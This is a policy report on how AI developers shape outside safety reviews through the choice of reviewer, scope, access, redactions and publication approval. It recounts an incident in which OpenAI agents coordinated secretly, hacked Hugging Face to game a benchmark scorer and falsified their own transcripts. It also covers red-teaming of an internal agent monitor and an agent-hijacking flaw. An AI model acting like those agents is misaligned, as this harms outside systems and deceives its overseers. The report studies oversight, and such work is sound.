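# Conflicts of interest in AI safety reviews that the developer commissions or hosts

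## How outside reviews of AI developers are set up

In an outside review of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine its models, safeguards or conduct. This report concerns the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most reviewers are small nonprofits, though some are startups or consulting firms. Reviewers most need access to unreleased models, training records, monitoring logs and the engineers who understand them. These are all inside the company, which for now largely decides who gets access.

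Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outside reviewers access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The paper proposes stricter audits, and its authors include staff of several reviewing organisations. Developers can also substantially influence a review's timing, scope and publication. The company under review therefore typically chooses its own reviewer, which typically hopes to be invited back. People in the field disagree about how much harm this does and who should control the reviews instead. Much depends on the details of the arrangements, which differ more than the shared label "independent" suggests.

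### Kinds of review

The most common kind of outside review is a test of the model before release. The developer gives a reviewer access to a nearly finished model, usually through an API (an interface that lets the reviewer's software send prompts and receive answers), and the reviewer measures what the model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or virology. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it has used such tests since the launch of GPT-4 and describes two related kinds of review. In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiments instead of running new ones. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helps.

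A reviewer can also examine a developer's own account of its risks. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California) has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

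An incident investigation examines something that went wrong. For example, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research looked into the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the developer platform Hugging Face. A compliance audit checks a company's conduct against a written standard, such as a statute or the company's own safety policy.

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that tests through an API miss risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises AI internally, such as the risk that its monitors would fail to catch a misbehaving agent. They count a March 2026 METR exercise as the first embedded assessment. In that exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic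 uses to monitor its internal agents. They count the Hugging Face investigation as the second, so a review can be both an investigation and an embedded assessment.

A review is *commissioned* if the developer asks and pays for it, as in Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. It is *invited* if the developer hosts it and provides access but does not pay the reviewer, as with METR's risk assessments. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or credits for using its models. Some decline, so the same test can be commissioned from one organisation and invited from another.

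The law requires some reviews. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois statute, SB 315, which requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance. They also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must have qualified external evaluators test their models. However, a developer that is required to undergo a review may still be able to choose the reviewer, and a company that must retain an auditor is still the auditor's client.

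### The pledges of September 2026 and the contracts that followed

Embedded assessments were small pilots until the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Soon after, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that he called "morally binding". Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it and agreed, among other things, to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. CNBC (2026) pointed out that it was still undecided who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see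 and whom they would report to.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

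Anthropic is sorting its reviewers into three tiers. Reviewers in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, started in the lowest tier.

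OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), with a further assessment of monitoring planned.
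- Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI itself uses to check its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal computations during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics compared these contracts with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The critics have the stronger case on whether the promise has been kept so far, because Transluce, one of the assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment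 Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The blogger thezvi also complains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was Amodei's stated reason for embedding evaluators.

### What ties reviewers to developers

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money or future access, that creates a risk of distorting someone's professional judgment. The conflict exists whether or not the distortion occurs. A doctor who takes fees from a drug manufacturer has a conflict even if every prescription is sound, and the fees alone do not prove that any prescription was wrong. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold shows that a reviewer with ties to a developer can publish something unwelcome, but it does not show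 which other questions METR might have pursued if it had needed nothing from the company.

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, but it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter use. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that its work with non-public models and its subsidised use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also said that it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. It is funded by donors. CNBC reported that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts money promised rather than received.

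Refusing fees does not end a reviewer's dependence on developers for access. METR's website lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, all dealt with DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese systems that anyone can download. METR's donor funding is also partly tied to access. In its *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR credits its most ambitious assessment to "unprecedented access" to internal models and information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If a developer shut METR out, METR would therefore lose some of the work that it shows to donors, as well as the computing.

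The other reviewers get their money in different ways. Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, is a nonprofit like METR and worked alongside it at OpenAI. Apollo Research studies deceptive models and also promotes a tool called Watcher on the website where it published *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If Apollo hopes to sell Watcher to AI developers, it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them that METR lacks.

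For-profit reviewers answer to investors or clients. Vals AI, a startup that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's role as an assessor includes improving the developer's training runs, which makes it look much like a contractor. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation work, and Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies.

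Owning shares in a developer would give a reviewer a direct conflict of interest, because a bad report could lower their value. Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule will matter more if Anthropic goes ahead with its planned stock market listing, since a former employee who joined a reviewing organization might still own shares. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because a reviewer that cannot do its work without the developer's models depends on the developer even if the developer doesn't pay it.

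Reviewers can also have personal or professional ties to the people they assess. METR disclosed that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff of AI developers. It also disclosed that some people involved in the assessment had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that the necessary expertise is so scarce that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

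Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction, because an auditor who expects a job at a company next year may go easy on it now. Developers also worry that a departing reviewer could take their trade secrets to a rival, and Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods among the protections against this. OpenAI's protocols for the November pilots have a heading for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

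### Who decides what the report says

Contracts give developers several powers over a reviewer's text, which press accounts often confuse. *Editorial control* is the final say over a report's findings, emphasis and wording. A *redaction right* lets the developer remove specified information before publication, such as trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. A *right to comment* is weaker, because the developer can read a draft and point out errors, but the reviewer decides what to change. Brundage and colleagues favour giving companies a structured chance to correct facts, so long as they gain no undue influence over the conclusions.

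A fourth power, approval before publication, is the strongest because a company that can refuse permission does not have to argue over wording. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it reviews and approves assessors' publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released with that statement require its written approval before any publication and do not limit refusals to those two grounds. Anthropic's lowest tier also requires approval.

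An outside reviewer can have formal editorial control and still have much of its evidence redacted. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

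Readers know the extent of the cuts because METR had the right to publish a *redaction statement*, a notice of whether the developer removed anything important to the conclusions. Reviewers do not always have that right. METR and Redwood lacked it in a pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

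A developer can also approve disclosures before the reviewer writes the public report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR prepared a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

### One review from start to finish

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI makes a good specimen, since Transluce published the main terms in November 2026, before the work began.

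OpenAI's influence starts with the choice of reviewer, since no outside body assigned Transluce to the task. OpenAI must also approve each member of the embedded team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has obvious reasons to vet people who will handle its secrets, but this screening also means that the developer helps judge whether its reviewers are independent.

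Transluce's review will cover the tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded). A later assessment is meant to cover how the results feed into decisions to release a model. OpenAI can set a narrower scope than the reviewer wanted. In a footnote to its announcement, it acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

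OpenAI supplies the data within the review's scope. Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also gets selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs and documents explaining the company's safety arguments. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce has kept the right to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so OpenAI faces some public scrutiny if it refuses.

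Assessors can also get evidence from staff, and the terms of Apollo Research's parallel pilot are more explicit about this. NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

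Employees may be cautious about communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October over the handling of sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Outside reviewers often have little time. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, which is much longer than reviewers get for some tests before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, and SecureBio ended up with four. Under a standard that several reviewers have adopted, 20 or more are often needed. SecureBio cut its list of questions to fit the time it had, so short access can narrow a review even if the developer doesn't forbid any questions.

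OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. A reviewer runs a model many times to find rare behaviour, so a small computing allowance would limit the search, just as a narrow scope would. Disputes over access or redactions go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is independent of management, but the process has no arbiter from outside the OpenAI organisations.

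OpenAI receives the report before release and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce has editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, it may not publish any results about internal-only models. The committee will receive the complete findings, while the public will read only about models that OpenAI has released. Outsiders have no other way to learn about the internal models, although they can test the released ones themselves, if less thoroughly.

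Finally, the developer has leverage over reviewers because it decides whether to invite them back. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled its details. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, so Transluce will probably be drafting its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment. SecureBio is in a similar position with Anthropic, which has said it will consider giving the group more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

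## What developers could restrict and redact in four reviews

Transluce published its terms before it started work, so nobody can yet tell how those terms will affect its findings. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident is finished, and the investigators left an unusually full record of what they requested from OpenAI, what they received and what OpenAI removed from their report.

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a shared message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.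 Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took part under contract to METR. They accepted no fee from OpenAI, which makes this an invited review.

### Seven questions, eighteen days

OpenAI and the investigators settled the scope on 29 July, and work on OpenAI's premises began that evening. They agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part in the attack, did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and did it intend to release them?
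- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did copies of the models collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
- Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

Six of these resemble questions that METR had proposed the day before, in a post on how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. A developer has an obvious interest in that question, since it would rather find fault with the test than with its model. But the question was fair. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to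 look for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not include three questions that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a pattern of similar incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and what might correct it. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

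Most of the agreed questions are therefore about the agents, while most of the excluded ones are about OpenAI. The report describes almost hour by hour how the agents organised themselves, but not how well OpenAI's defences performed during that time.

This division was hard to maintain. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they acted on one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue this because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope. They also could not examine whether the main model might influence OpenAI's products indirectly, for instance by generating training data for other models. For the benchmark, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its filters against hacking. The investigators thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents'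 actions, but testing this was also out of scope.

OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access to an internal software repository that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The end date has independent support, because Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July and the transcripts agree. Only OpenAI's statement supports the start date, because the agreement did not allow the investigators to check whether agents had gained such access earlier. Almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later anyway.

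The window is long enough for an account of the attack on Hugging Face, but much too short to show whether the attack was isolated. OpenAI said in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both fell outside the window. The investigators also could not assess whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets. Some of their data ran past 13 July, but they ended their graphs there because later activity was out of scope.

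Excluding some days also weakened the evidence about the days that were included. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained permissions that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete old messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the excluded days.

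### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit, which ended on 31 July, OpenAI initially gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 message board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of roughly 1.2 million entries, which reached them late on the last day.

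They had begun their draft on the premises, and OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the next morning. In the version they submitted that evening, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they were unsure how OpenAI had assembled the data and how much was missing.

OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. This is a sensible way to find an attack, but it can miss agents that contributed without leaving the expected traces. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader dataset that would let them check how much of the relevant activity they had seen. They added that they were happy to go ahead with the existing data if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose the existing data, saying it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

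The investigators returned to the premises on 5 and 6 August and measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and traced three of those to the agents that had written them. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. In a larger test of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, OpenAI could trace only a quarter. Allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

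OpenAI shared that result on 12 August and invited the investigators back to examine a fuller collection. The investigators listed what they would need to verify that the collection was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. On 15 and 16 August the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Some overlapped with the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and they believed six more came from agents in the collection. They concluded they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

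The extra data and time changed the findings. The investigators learned only on this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, although all the cases they saw were small tests. One of the seven agreed questions was whether the agents had concealed their actions. If the investigators had published in early August, their answer would have lacked one of its most important facts, even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

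The investigators deserve credit for measuring the gap, and so does OpenAI for confirming it with a larger test whose result reflected badly on its selection of data. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could only request data, and the improvement depended on OpenAI letting them return. They also had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed no sign of redaction.

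OpenAI did not let the investigators query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. It said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. There are good security reasons to lock away a model that has just taken part in a large hacking campaign. But this meant that nobody could test how the model behaved in a similar situation, so the investigators could study only what the agents had already done.

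Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI supplied the computing for free, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth. At their request, OpenAI also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. When the model's hacking filters interfered with the analysis, OpenAI gave them a version without the filters.

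GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that its summaries made the agents' conduct look better than it was. They saw no specific case of it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A rival company's model would not have had this conflict, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

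So OpenAI had supplied the evidence, the tool for analysing it and the budget. The investigators say, plausibly, that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI assistance. Even with it, they ran out of time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve automated searches they ran across the full set of transcripts. Those three searches concerned large joint projects, the structure of the agents' teams and attempts to evade security checks.

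### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the high-level scope and terms of their engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could redact nearly everything in the report except the description of the review itself.

OpenAI redacted material mainly to protect intellectual property. It removed some figures, some context on how it had trained and used the main model, and an explanation of how the investigators estimated the length of certain gaps in the transcripts. It also removed part of one agent's name. OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe each cut, so readers can often see that something is missing and roughly what kind of material it was.

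A limit on quotation affected the report more. The private version contained over a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. This is a loss in a report that has to explain how the agents reasoned, because their reasoning is often cryptic and readers can't check a paraphrase against the original words. In one place the investigators left out a passage because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

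OpenAI also gave feedback on matters other than confidentiality. In response, the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes are harder to detect than redactions because they leave no visible gap in the text. The investigators say they stand by their substantive claims, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage future invitations influenced some of their judgment calls.

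OpenAI could review everything the investigators wrote about the incident before they published it. It commented on a first draft on 2 August and sent redactions on 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators published on 26 August. OpenAI released its own account of the incident the same day. That account drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope.

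The redaction statement at the top of the report says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The value of this assurance depends on what the reviewer counts as important. In its earlier Frontier Risk Report, which covered several developers, METR acknowledged that the companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its key claims, but it did not qualify its redaction statement on that account. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. An unqualified redaction statement is therefore good evidence that the company's review did not change the conclusions, but the company may still have removed some of the material that made them persuasive.

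The investigators mention no limit on OpenAI's reasons for redacting non-public information. Apollo Research later got better terms in its November agreement. According to thezvi, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### The dispute over the scope

In the New York Times, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research criticised the investigation's scope as too narrow. His objection is especially credible because Redwood supplied one of the three investigators, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the result.

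Some forum commenters went further. One argued that the power to redact gave OpenAI broad editorial control, that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that OpenAI could punish criticism by withdrawing access or free tokens. The charge of editorial control is overstated. OpenAI could delete non-public facts, but it had no right to write the conclusions, and the investigators published several findings unfavourable to the company. For example, they reported that over 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. The investigators also reported that OpenAI's early selection of transcripts had covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

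The commenter is right that OpenAI had leverage, because it could have ended the arrangement after the first visit. The investigators would then have had to publish with the thinner data or not at all.

The investigators described OpenAI as very forthcoming, citing the more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, the high usage limits and the staff who made time for them during a busy period. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers over the three visits. They called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations of this kind.

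Their praise is compatible with the complaint about scope. OpenAI was generous with evidence that bore on the seven questions, and provided more as the investigators asked for it, but the list of questions and the dates covered stayed the same. The investigation could reasonably please someone who wanted to know what the agents had done, but a thousand more transcripts from the same week would have done little to show whether OpenAI had been careless or was now safe.

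The narrow scope was defensible for a first investigation. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and its understanding of the incident was changing while the outsiders worked. Three people with a few days could hardly have assessed the company's safeguards, training and repairs in addition to the attack. But the agreement's terms, as the investigators described them, did not provide for anyone outside OpenAI to assess the omitted subjects later.

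### How the terms compare with other reviews

METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was a simpler kind of review that tested one model. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. When readers on a forum asked about the redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed what OpenAI had removed: details and wording about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given the company on 1 August. Sato said the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought this kind of pre-publication review by the company was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

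METR (2026) disclosed a similar arrangement for its June 2026 evaluation of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR attributed the approval requirement to the sensitive information it had received. That reason justifies review by lawyers more easily than review by communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation.

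*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 22 October 2026) describes the third comparison, a pilot test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. One employee of METR and one of Redwood examined the system from 21 July to 11 August. Their main tasks were to estimate how much of the agents' activity it covered and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it.

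The reviewers could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The broadcaster CNA reported that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that their company-issued devices never left the premises.

The private report from this pilot ran to 61 pages. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from it. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the reviewers said they had not intended the pilot to give the public full transparency about the system.

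The pilot overlapped with the first two visits of the Hugging Face investigation, so METR and Redwood were working at OpenAI under two sets of terms at the same time. Only one set allowed them to publish a redaction statement. A general policy of any of the three organisations cannot explain this difference, so it must have come from what they negotiated for each project. Readers can therefore infer little about a review's terms from the names of the participants.

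| Review | Scope | Access | OpenAI's power over the public text | What readers could learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025, as Sato described it | One model, in its "thinking" version | Included the model's reasoning | Review before publication | Three kinds of removed material, which a METR employee listed on a forum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026, by METR | One model, including its performance on software tasks | Final version and one with fewer restrictions, raw chains of thought, answers to a questionnaire | Approval by communications and legal staff | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
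| Hugging Face incident, August 2026, by Wijk and colleagues | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Removal of any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms | A redaction statement, plus notes where the investigators and OpenAI could agree on wording |
| Monitoring pilot, October 2026, by Rein and Kaufman | One monitoring system as it stood on 21 July | Internal code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen staff | Publication of a broad summary only, with removal of sensitive information | That OpenAI had a right to redact, but not what it removed |

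The rows do not show a steady improvement. The pilot gave the reviewers much deeper access than the GPT-5 evaluation, but they could tell the public less about what OpenAI had removed. A company may well insist on tighter control over publication when it lets outsiders see more, because they could then reveal more that harms it. If so, the best-informed reviewers will sometimes be the least able to share what they know. According to CNA's report, the reviewers expected more transparency in future evaluations, and Transluce's right to say when restrictions affect its conclusions is a step in that direction.

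The table also suggests that limits on scope can keep more from the public than redaction does. Someone outside the company has at least seen a redacted finding and may be able to say whether it mattered, but no outside reviewer looks into a question the company has ruled out, so there is nothing for a redaction statement to cover.

If OpenAI had given up its right to redact the Hugging Face report, readers would have gained at least seventy more quotations from the agents, some missing figures and some information about how the company trained its research model. If OpenAI had kept that right but let the investigators examine its safeguards, readers might have learned why the agents could carry on for days, which matters much more than the redacted material for judging whether something similar will happen again. They might also have learned whether the planned repairs were likely to work.

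OpenAI could not use redactions to override one right, which let the investigators describe their scope and terms. This right was valuable because the description showed readers that nobody asked about the safeguards. Without it, readers could easily have mistaken a long and candid report on the agents for a full account of the incident.

A developer can also set a review's scope without negotiating a list of questions, by writing the document that the reviewer assesses. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The reviewer of such a report starts from the risks and arguments that the company chose to write about, and may have to make an extra effort to raise others. A review can also cover only part of the document. For Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR published one review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes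 settings and another of the section on automated research. The reviews' titles state those limits, but a headline saying that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report would leave them out.

The monitoring pilot is the clearest exception to the pattern, because the restrictions on publication probably kept more from the public than the limits on scope did. The public has only a summary of the 61 pages OpenAI has about the weaknesses of its monitoring. Scope also mattered, because the reviewers assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July and did not evaluate the changes OpenAI was already making to expand it. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Even someone who had read all 61 pages would therefore not know how well the system works now.

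## The case for reviews on terms agreed with the developer

Reviewers accept restrictions like those on the monitoring pilot because they think a limited look inside a company is much better than none. On this view, the developer and the reviewer should negotiate the scope, access and publication terms of each review themselves, at least until laws or common standards exist. They should then tell readers what they agreed.

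OpenAI published its own version of this view in September 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, its principles include agreeing in advance on what the reviewer will assess, keeping access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits, and protecting confidential information in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) highlights another principle, which gives the company time to fix problems before the reviewer publishes them.

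Reviewers tend to defend the arrangement as a beginning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedded evaluations "a good first step", but warns that they "may not amount to much" if reviewers lack access or resources, or if developers ignore the findings. Even thezvi, who criticised OpenAI's November agreements at length, told readers to "be happy that this is happening at all".

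The strongest argument for these reviews is that, without them, the public would have only the developer's account of its internal systems. Outsiders can test a released model for themselves, but they can't read an internal agent's logs or interview the engineer who built its monitor unless the developer lets them.

### What developers want to protect

Anthropic and OpenAI feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets, according to two people who described the companies' contract talks to Reuters. Reviewers who work inside a company may see how it trains its models, and a rival could learn a lot from one careless paragraph in their report. So the company can reasonably ask to remove particular technical details. It can also keep reviewers away from material they don't need, as Anthropic does with its model architecture. But a reviewer can usually explain how serious a risk is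 without explaining how the company built the model, so the fear of leaks doesn't justify a veto over the whole report.

The information needed to assess a risk is sometimes also a trade secret. Competitors would like to know how much Anthropic's models speed up its research, and METR needed the same information to support its October conclusions about risk. Someone with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrowly defined right to redact, and the reviewer would say whether the redactions were material. That would stop a company from removing a conclusion because it was unfavourable, but the company and the reviewer could still disagree about what counts as a secret.

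Developers also worry that reviewers will take information to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing having lab employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Controls on people and devices are a sensible response to this danger, but control over the report is not, because reviewers can pass on what they remember without publishing anything.

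Both precautions also have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to a reviewer while a colleague is watching. And if the ban on simultaneous work covered whole organisations instead of individuals, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the company it chose would have more leverage over it.

Some findings would help attackers if they were published before the developer fixed the flaws. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that CAISI found. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and publishing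 the method before OpenAI had fixed the flaws would have been reckless.

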